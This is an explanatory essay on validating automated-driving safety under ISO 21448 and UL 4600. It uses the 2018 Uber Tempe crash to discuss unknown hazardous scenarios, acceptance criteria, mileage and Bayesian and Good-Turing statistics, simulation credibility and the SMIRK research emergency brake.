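A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. The first is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The second is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with sheets of ice on the roof of a lorry. A car behind the lorry has a performance insufficiency if its sensors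 can barely detect the ice, so that it follows too closely. It has an insufficiency of specification if its developers specified a poor evasive manoeuvre, so that it swerves dangerously when the ice falls.

Most of what went wrong in Tempe came from the specification. Uber's engineers had decided that the software should discard the tracking history, treat unknown objects as stationary and delay emergency braking, and it did all three as specified.

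The unstable classification is harder to categorise because NTSB explains it in two ways. In describing the recorded data, it says the system failed to recognise a pedestrian because its design did not consider jaywalkers. In its analysis, it notes that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS, which would make the failure a performance insufficiency. The remedies differ, because engineers can correct a bad rule by rewriting it, but a better classifier needs more data and training and will still make some mistakes.

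Uber later rewrote its software's rules to keep an object's history when its classification changed, allow for people crossing mid-block, and brake without the delay, even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. When Uber ran the crash data through a version from September 2018, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the problem in this situation, but weak evidence about others, because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

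The NTSB does not describe the classifier's training data, so it is unclear whether that data included a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The rules for using the classifier's output mattered more than its mistakes, because an object moving steadily towards the car's lane is a reason to slow down whether it is a bicycle, a pedestrian or something that no training set contains.

ISO's model also includes the operator's behaviour. Indirect misuse is conduct that does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it harder to control, such as falling asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system. If the vehicle should have detected this foreseeable misuse but could not, that inability also counts as the result of a functional insufficiency. Uber's car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a system that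 sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

Putze and colleagues point out that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO's definitions of a hazard and a triggering condition both depend on it. In Tempe, driving at 72 km/h was not obviously hazardous with a person 100 metres ahead, but it was at 30 metres. Two test teams that drew the line at different distances could count different numbers of hazardous events in the same recordings. Putze and colleagues propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The two terms would then no longer be defined by each other, but a test team would still have to choose the distance.

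### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts the scenarios relevant to a system into four areas, according to whether the developers know them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Whether a scenario is hazardous under ISO 21448 depends on the system as well as on the road. A pedestrian crossing mid-block was hazardous for the software that Uber used in March 2018 but, if Uber's simulation is right, was no longer hazardous for the version it had that September. An update can also make a previously harmless scenario hazardous.

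*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) gives the most detailed second-hand account of the clauses that tell developers what to do. Developers first specify the system (Clause 5), then analyse its hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable (Clause 6). Next, they search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (Clause 7), which moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2.

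If the risk is too high, developers modify the system under Clause 8 of ISO 21448, which should move scenarios from area 2 (known and hazardous) to area 1 (known and not hazardous). They can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to a person or take measures against misuse. Uber took nearly all of these measures after the crash. Besides changing the software, it cut the maximum test speed from about 72 to 40 km/h, confined testing to a loop of about 1.6 kilometres and put a second operator back in the car.

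Developers next plan their tests (Clause 9), evaluate the known scenarios (Clause 10) and explore the unknown ones (Clause 11). *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which applies the standard to AI in driving automation, describes the process as a loop in which developers go back and modify the system if the risk does not meet the criteria at any of these steps.

Much of the Tempe scenario was known before the crash, so it does not belong entirely in area 3. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they regularly encountered them. NTSB wrote that people crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk" when testing in cities. Perhaps nobody at Uber had foreseen how an unstable classification would combine with the loss of tracking history, but a team that asked what would happen if a person crossed mid-block should have found at least part of the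 problem. A scenario that a manufacturer's own drivers have seen should count as known, even if the manufacturer failed to pass that information on.

### How developers choose acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion states what counts as the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. ISO lets developers choose criteria with or without numbers.

They can derive one from traffic statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes ISO's example, which concerns emergency braking when there is nothing to brake for. The car behind may run into the braking car, so ISO's example requires that such false braking happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If vehicles travel M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is:

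B = M / A

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. Developers should use a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, because both make B larger and the criterion stricter. They can also add a safety factor, such as a factor of 2, which would allow one false braking event per 4 million kilometres.

This criterion is cautious in one respect, since not every false braking event causes a collision. But the system cannot prevent all the collisions that human drivers cause, so the benefit meant to offset the new risk is smaller than the formula implies.

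Another option is to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires developers to assess whether further measures are feasible. This works for a known weakness, such as a camera that performs badly at night, because engineers can estimate what a better camera would cost and how much it would help. For situations nobody has identified, they can only judge whether searching further for them or adding a more general precaution would be worth the effort.

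Developers can also compare the system's effect with one that drivers already cope with. In ISO's example, a lane-keeping system steers when it should not, but drivers can correct it if the push is no stronger than a gust of wind from the side. This approach suits unseen situations particularly well because a limit on the steering force applies whatever caused the error. But it requires an attentive driver, and no accepted effect is comparable to driving into a pedestrian.

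Other options come from outside the car industry. GAMAB, a principle known by its French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. Minimum endogenous mortality uses the lowest natural death rate in the population as its benchmark. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study based on the preliminary specification, also discusses comparing a system's behaviour with that of human drivers.

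Developers need to estimate risk without treating connected events as independent. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that ISO requires developers to consider how the probability of a triggering condition depends on the scenario. Suppose the software misinterprets someone on one trip in 1,000, and someone is in the car's path on one trip in 1,000. If these events were independent, they would coincide on one trip in a million. In Tempe, the person the software misinterpreted was also the person in the car's path. If that were always so, the two events would coincide on one trip in 1,000.

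Putze and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for requiring too little. They note that it never requires developers to express risk as a number, and contrast this with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. Its initial risk evaluation also covers only whether severity and controllability are zero and leaves out exposure, which they see as a step back from the integrity levels of ISO 26262.

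Leaving out exposure has an advantage for unseen situations, though, because analysts cannot drop a hazard just because it is rare, as they can under ISO 26262.

### Release with unknown hazardous scenarios remaining

Clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers unknown scenarios in about two of the standard's 181 pages. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, it requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unidentified hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. It does not require them to show that no such scenarios remain. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary based on a committee draft, explains that this is because nobody can test every scenario that may occur.

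Developers can look for unknown scenarios by varying known ones, systematically or at random. Starting from the Tempe crash, they might change the pedestrian's speed, the lighting or what she was pushing. They can also explore real roads and run long tests with a fleet. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but notes that the standard does not supply the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability.

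Under Clause 12, developers review the results of all the earlier steps, argue that they have achieved the SOTIF and use this argument as the basis for a recommendation on release. The standard therefore permits release while area 3 still contains scenarios, provided that developers meet these conditions:

- The residual risk is below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users (Clause 7).
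- The probability of the known hazardous scenarios complies with the validation targets, the test results that developers set in advance as evidence for the criteria (Clause 10).
- The residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the criteria with sufficient confidence, and the tests as a whole represent the range of possible scenarios (Clause 11).
- The evidence supports an argument that the SOTIF has been achieved (Clause 12).
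- A process for monitoring vehicles in service is defined before release (Clause 13).

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) organises its safety argument in a similar way. It requires reducing the risk from known hazardous scenarios and having sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown ones will not violate any criterion. According to Putze and colleagues, the German regulation on autonomous vehicles requires a state-of-the-art safety assessment, and compliance with ISO 21448 is enough to meet that requirement.

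The condition about specific road users matters because an average can hide a danger to a small group. Suppose a fleet injures half as many pedestrians as human drivers do, but fails to detect wheelchair users at night. The fleet might meet the criterion on average, but the manufacturer could not release the car once it knew about the problem. By the same reasoning, Uber could not have released its software to the public if it had recognised how the software treated people crossing mid-block.

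This protection covers only known scenarios, so a manufacturer has some reason not to search hard for others. Clause 11 counters this by requiring evidence about unknown scenarios, but the published accounts give no general figure for how much confidence is "sufficient".

ISO added Clause 13, on vehicles in service, in the 2022 edition. Manufacturers have to check, among other things, whether their estimate of the residual risk was accurate. They may also need to reconsider that estimate if they find a new hazard or triggering condition, or if traffic rules change. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that on-board recorders can capture scenarios in which the system reacted to an emergency, the driver took over unexpectedly or the car ended its trip in a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop.

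These recordings depend on someone or something reacting. If an ADS fails to recognise a pedestrian and passes half a metre from them while nobody in the car is paying attention, none of these three events occurs. Situations absent from the training data can easily produce such near misses, so manufacturers also need other sources, such as complaints, police reports and samples of ordinary driving.

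### Machine learning in Annex D

ISO recognised from the start that ISO 21448 would matter for machine learning. The standard's introduction gives three examples of what can cause hazardous behaviour without a fault: failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, lack of robustness to varying inputs or conditions, and unexpected decisions. It describes these as relevant to systems that use machine learning, and lists insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms as within the standard's scope.

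Annex D of ISO 21448 has a part called "Implications for machine learning", which took up about six pages in the 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The annex is informative, not binding. The published standard's bibliography includes works on estimating uncertainty in neural networks and on interpreting what they have learned.

Under ISO 21448, an ML component has to meet the same requirement for unknown scenarios as any other part of the system. The standard's binding clauses do not set a minimum size for a training set or require an out-of-distribution detector. Developers can therefore choose their own methods, but a regulator or buyer cannot conclude from compliance alone that the car has any particular safeguard against unfamiliar inputs.

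### Can anyone show that the unknown area is small?

People often describe the purpose of ISO 21448 as shrinking the hazardous areas. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the overall goal as reducing the number of known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The main objection is that nobody can count unidentified scenarios. If a team discovers 500 hazardous scenarios in a year, it has removed 500 from area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios), but it doesn't know whether 50 or 5 million are left.

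Reichenbächer and colleagues report that, according to ISO, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. Ten thousand unknown scenarios that each cause an injury once in 10 trillion kilometres together cause one injury per billion kilometres. A single unknown scenario that causes an injury once in a million kilometres causes injuries a thousand times as often.

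This answer is right but incomplete, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely the developers divide them. "A person pushes a bicycle across the road" is one scenario, but it becomes two if the developers distinguish between dark and light clothing, and hundreds if they add the weather, the lighting and the direction of travel. Dividing a scenario more finely does not put anyone in greater danger. Whether the developers met a requirement to make area 3 small would therefore depend partly on how they had written their list.

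Developers can therefore release a system without knowing what is in area 3 if they can put a limit on the harm it causes. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO expects them to do this through statistics-based testing. Developers can use a test fleet to measure how often something goes wrong, even if no one predicted the problem.

But engineers can measure the risk without learning how to reduce it. If a thousand unknown scenarios each cause hazardous behaviour once in 100 million kilometres, together they cause it once in 100,000 kilometres, and a fleet that drives a million kilometres will record about ten events. Ten events are enough for a rough estimate of the rate, but they will almost certainly come from ten different scenarios, and fixing all ten would remove only 1 per cent of the risk.

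The limit also holds only if the test drives resemble later use and the software remains comparable. For serious harm, the required distances are so long that Putze and colleagues consider direct proof by mileage infeasible for an ADS. They propose breaking the risk down into the probabilities of triggering conditions, hazardous behaviours and hazardous events, which developers could estimate separately. Their formula assumes that harm comes only from combinations developers have identified, so it helps with area 2 but not area 3.

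Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 900,000 kilometres if every trip covered the whole loop. The NTSB's summary of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, across all of Uber's test locations, includes none in which a test car hit a pedestrian. But operators were there to intervene when the software made a mistake, so this record could not establish how often the software would hit someone without them.

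## UL 4600 and the estimation of risk from situations never recorded

ISO 21448 requires developers to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, but largely lets them choose the form of the argument. UL 4600, the American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, focuses on the argument. The manufacturer writes this argument as a safety case, an independent assessor examines it, and the manufacturer keeps checking it against experience once the vehicles are in service.

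The hardest claims to support in a safety case are those about situations that no fleet has recorded. Statistical methods can bound the combined risk of these situations, but only under assumptions that road traffic often violates.

### What UL 4600 requires

The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, from March 2023. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) extends the safety case beyond the vehicle to anything else its safety relies on, such as roadside infrastructure and support services. The standard does not cover human supervision of the driving, so it would not have addressed the inattention of Uber's operator in Tempe.

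Each clause states a requirement and lists "prompt elements", which are points for the safety case to address. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL grades the prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and its lists of prompts as non-exhaustive. Design teams have to add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD), and they cannot excuse an overlooked hazard on the grounds that UL did not list it.

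UL 4600 is also more explicit about neural networks than ISO 26262. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it mentions non-determinism and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network, and that it requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A single passed test would hardly be enough to justify such a claim for a motion planner that generates random paths.

UL 4600 contains no number for acceptable risk and no pass/fail criteria, as OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Two manufacturers could both conform while claiming very different crash rates. Independent assessment, which The Robot Report lists among the standard's sections,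 is therefore more important, because the assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims instead of checking them against a fixed answer.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern* explains that SPIs are meant to detect safety measures that looked adequate during design but may not work in service.

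A safety case might claim that the fleet meets an object it cannot classify no more than once per 10,000 miles. Over a million miles, that allows about 100 such objects. If the vehicles record 140, the excess is too large to be explained by chance, and the manufacturer has to revise the argument even though nobody has been hurt. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in service, but a safety performance indicator ties each number to a claim, so the manufacturer knows in advance which part of the argument fails if the number misses its threshold.

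### The distance needed without a failure

The most direct evidence for a low crash rate is a long distance without a crash. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives T miles without a fatal crash is (1 − r)^T, which is close to e^(−rT) when r is small.

Developers who want to claim that the rate is below r have to drive so far that a car with exactly that rate would probably have crashed by then. For confidence C, such a car should have a chance of only 1 − C of reaching the end without a fatal crash:

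e^(−rT) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by r gives the distance:

T = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car has to drive about three times the average distance between failures at the target rate.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to American road deaths. The rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, they would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without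 one are enough at 95 per cent confidence.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles. About 96 people would die over that distance if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

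In this calculation, 95 per cent confidence means that a car with a rate worse than the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the car meets the target.

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when RAND published its report in 2016. Waymo, which took over Google's project, had passed 20 million by 2020, and robotaxi fleets have grown much larger since. Distance is therefore a smaller obstacle now, but deciding which miles count is harder.

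### Software updates and prior evidence

RAND's formula treats all the miles as trials of the same car in the same conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that updates may be weekly. RAND's 100 cars cover 420,000 miles in a week. If only the current version's miles counted, a week without a death would show only that the rate was below one death per 140,000 miles, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is about 650 times the human rate.

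Discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict after a small correction to one rule. But retraining can make the network lose old abilities, so keeping all the miles after retraining is too lenient.

Strigini (2025), in a reply also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. It sets an upper limit on what anyone could claim in the best possible conditions, and some companies' claims exceed it. Strigini's main criticism is that mileage is never the only evidence, since nobody would put a vehicle on the road without other reasons to think it safe.

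Bayesian methods can combine road testing with evidence from design reviews, simulation or experience with similar systems. They use that evidence to set an initial probability that the car is safe enough, then update it as the car drives. Zhao and colleagues developed a version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 per cent confident before road testing that the car meets a strict engineering goal. Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

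If θ is the confidence beforehand that the death rate is no higher than the goal ε, and p is the rate that the developers want to stay below, their confidence after n miles without a death is:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The formula reflects the least favourable case, in which a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car only just misses the target. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a hundredth of that. The distance then depends heavily on the starting point:

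| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |

Good prior evidence can thus cut about 200 million miles from RAND's figure, but the manufacturer then has to justify the 90 per cent figure. That justification also has to cover unseen situations, so the manufacturer faces part of the original problem before driving begins.

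A single death would also undo the reduction in required miles. If the assessor puts the lowest conceivable death rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, an example value from Zhao and colleagues, one death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the least favourable case, a good car would then almost never kill anyone, so one death would be strong evidence that the car is bad.

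*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because fewer summer scenarios involve bad conditions. At that level of confidence, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

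After 200 summer scenarios, the first thousand winter scenarios raise the confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. It then levels off, because more winter driving cannot show whether summer really is no worse than winter.

The paper leaves software updates to future work, but Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained ML component in a similar way, by linking the failure rates of the old and new versions. Miles driven with the old version would presumably count as evidence only to the extent that the assessor had grounds for thinking that retraining had made nothing worse. Manufacturers can also limit the harm while they collect new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal for staged deployment, in which the permitted exposure grows as safe driving accumulates.

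### The Good-Turing estimate

A fleet's crash-free record puts an upper limit on its estimated crash rate but does not show how many of the situations that occur on the road it has yet to meet. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing dealt with a similar problem while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Good published their method in 1953.

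To apply it to vehicles, engineers sort the surprising events in a fleet's log into types, such as "person carrying a large flat object". If the log contains N events, and N₁ types appear in it exactly once, then:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

With 10,000 events and 120 types that appear once, the chance is 120 / 10,000, or 1.2 per cent.

This works because we can treat an event removed at random from the log as if it were the next to arrive. The event is new only if no other event in the log has its type, and the chance of that is the fraction of logged events whose type appears only once.

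*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's mean squared error at about 0.61/N in the worst case. For 10,000 events, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with 1.2 per cent, though the error is smaller in most cases.

The estimate would work well as a safety performance indicator (SPI). If surprising events occur once every 1,000 miles and 1.2 per cent of them are of a new type, the fleet meets a new type about every 83,000 miles. A safety case with a claim of no more than one new type per 100,000 miles would then need revision.

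One previous encounter may not be enough to train or test a component, however. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the reasoning to situations that an ML system has met too rarely, with a threshold that engineers can choose. Suppose that another 80 types appear exactly twice in the log. Good and Turing's method gives a 1.6 per cent chance (2 × 80 / 10,000) that the next event belongs to a type that has appeared once so far. Including new types, 2.8 per cent of future events would belong to types with at most one example in the log.

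Like a count of scenarios under ISO 21448, the estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the events. It is zero if they file everything under "obstacle", because no type then appears only once, and 100 per cent if they treat every event as unique. They should therefore fix the sorting rules before they look at the log, and an assessor should check that the types match differences that affect the software. Even then, the estimate covers only how often new types occur, not how dangerous they are.

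### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Many developers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, showed with simple arithmetic why this may not make a vehicle much safer. The argument works with any numbers of the same proportions. Imagine two fleets that each meet a surprise once per 1,000 miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
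|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Surprises in the first million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types met by then | All 10 | About 995, or 1 per cent |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new type | Practically zero | About 99 per cent |
| Average distance between surprises after fixing every type met | No surprises left | About 1,010 miles |

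After a million miles, fleet A has met each type of surprise about 100 times, and its engineers can fix them all. Over the same distance, fleet B's engineers have to fix a hundred times as many problems, and this increases the average distance between surprises by 10 miles. Halving fleet B's rate of surprises would take about 69 million miles and 50,000 fixes.

The fleets logged the same number of surprises, so their failure counts are identical, but their Good-Turing estimates differ because nearly every type of surprise in fleet B's log appears only once.

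Fleet B has a heavy tail, meaning many events that are each rare but together common. Whether real roads resemble fleet B is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) criticize the lack of a rigorous definition or proper analysis of the "long-tail challenge". Koopman has since become more definite, writing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that the number of these rare events is infinite for practical purposes, and that companies have learned at great expense that they cannot catch them all.

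The argument's weakest assumption is that each fix cures only one type of surprise. Uber, for example, changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, which could help with any object that the classifier labels inconsistently. If fleet B's 100,000 types fall into 1,000 families of 100, and one fix cures a whole family, the fleet will have met about 63 per cent of the families after a million miles. Fixing those families increases the distance between surprises from 1,000 to about 2,700 miles, whereas curing one type per fix adds only 10 miles.

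How widely each fix carries over to other situations therefore matters as much as the number of surprises. Rules that apply to any solid object should carry over well. Retraining is less certain to do so, and Koopman warns that it sometimes fails to fix even the case that prompted it. He suspects this is a problem with end-to-end networks, where engineers may struggle to work out what data would correct a faulty behavior.

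Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls for vehicles that detect surprises and stay safe, rather than vehicles prepared for every surprise in advance. Robotaxi companies now rely partly on remote assistants, people who help when the software has low confidence. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, and an over-confident ML component may not. An assistant may also need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is too long if someone is already stepping into the road.

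### Where the assumptions fail

The no-failure formula, the Good-Turing estimate and the two-fleet calculation all assume stable conditions. A Good-Turing estimate of 1.2 per cent from a desert city would not hold during a fleet's first snowy winter. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that a change of place or season can leave a different set of unusual cases unresolved. New kinds of vehicle and changes in local habits have the same effect even if the fleet stays where it is. Software updates can also make part of the log obsolete.

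The calculations also treat events as independent, but every car in a fleet has the same software defects. Koopman, Kane and Black also identify outside causes that affect many cars at once, such as blizzards, clock changes and pedestrians in Halloween costumes. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles on Halloween add 100,000 miles to the log, but those miles cover only one Halloween. If costumes cause detection errors, many of the cars may fail on the same evening, before the manufacturer can send out a correction.

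Assessors can account for some dependence between events in their statistics. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that failures in close succession require more additional testing than the same number of isolated failures. But an assessor needs some idea of how events might be connected, and a cause that nobody has thought of can connect them.

Finally, a person or system has to notice a surprise for it to be counted. Missed events affect RAND's calculation least, because few deaths go unrecorded. They can invalidate a Good-Turing estimate, which leaves out unlogged near misses, however often they occur. Engineers can find some of these near misses by comparing camera and lidar recordings after the drive.

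Even when failures are recorded, the records may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that if the log doesn't record the type of each failure, an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when trying to use it cautiously.

### Splitting the target into testable parts

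If nobody can drive far enough to test a whole vehicle, engineers can test its parts and calculate the combined risk. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a vehicle-level acceptance criterion this way, but Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, find the standard vague about how.

Their framework was the basis for the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Engineers set a criterion for the whole vehicle, identify hazard scenarios and design redundant protection for them. They then measure how often the components fail in each scenario, and simulate the complete system many times to estimate the risk. A sensitivity analysis identifies the uncertain quantities that affect the estimate most, which helps the engineers decide where to collect more data.

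Werling and colleagues illustrate the saving with three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To avoid giving the first sensor a failure rate of zero, the calculation adds one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters. The estimated rates are then p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same person is:

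p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the car as a whole would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, an assumption that could easily fail in unseen situations. Suppose all three sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because a sheet of plywood hides almost the whole body. The car would then fail to brake about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such pedestrian, so the test would probably not reveal the problem.

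Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis that failures are independent, but their framework includes a separate step for failures that depend on each other. Engineers can measure that dependence only under conditions they know to examine. The range of possible conditions is limited in a motorway traffic jam, so the method is more convincing there than it would be in a city.

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve split the safety case instead of the risk figure. Using an end-to-end system as their example, they divide the argument into requirements, testing and service on the road, and check each phase under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

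Developers also have to write down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and either answer them or explicitly accept them as residual risk. No team can fully answer the defeater "The test scenarios leave out something dangerous", so it would stay in the safety case as an accepted risk, where an assessor could see it and ask what the team had done to reduce it.

### Simulation and its credibility

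Simulation lets engineers produce rare events on demand. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry on one trip in 100,000, engineers can simulate this on every tenth trip and count each resulting collision as one ten-thousandth of a collision. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the same average risk as ordinary simulation with far fewer trips.

Estimating the risk from an unrecorded event by simulation requires a good estimate of how often the event really happens and a simulator in which sensors and pedestrians behave realistically. A neural network that processes camera images may react differently to a computer-generated child than to a real one, and such an error affects every simulated trip.

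ISO has published two documents on these problems. ISO 34505, published in June 2025, sets out how to evaluate scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to turn them into test cases. ISO/PAS 34506 is about the simulator. ISO (2026) dates its publication to 7 October 2026, and Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported it on 5 November.

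ISO/PAS 34506 is a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments at three levels: how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. It covers open-loop tests, in which the software processes a fixed sequence of inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car's actions change what happens next. According to Highways News, manufacturers can use it to support their evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

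ISO excludes individual simulation models, such as a model of one sensor, and the performance of the driving system. A qualified simulation environment therefore makes a result more believable but does not establish that the car is safe. Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" also still applies. Engineers can use importance sampling to give a rare event more weight, but it cannot produce an event that the simulator is unable to generate.

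## SMIRK: an emergency brake that rejects unfamiliar images

A car may be able to recognise that an input is unfamiliar, even if nobody simulated that input beforehand. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the risk from unseen objects as high and list out-of-distribution (OOD) detection among the remedies. SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for pedestrians, is a rare case where engineers added an OOD detector to a braking system and published results with and without it.

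In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released SMIRK's code, training data and complete safety case in April 2022, two months before ISO 21448 became a full standard. They came from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

### When SMIRK brakes

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. The pedestrian is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. A kneeling road worker would be outside the ODD.

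The team's hazard analysis identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person could die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something harmless, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. SMIRK therefore has to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It decides in five steps:

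1. Radar reports an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. It continues if this is under four seconds.
2. A neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, the OOD detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A few handwritten rules reject physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
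5. If nothing has rejected the detection, SMIRK brakes with full force.

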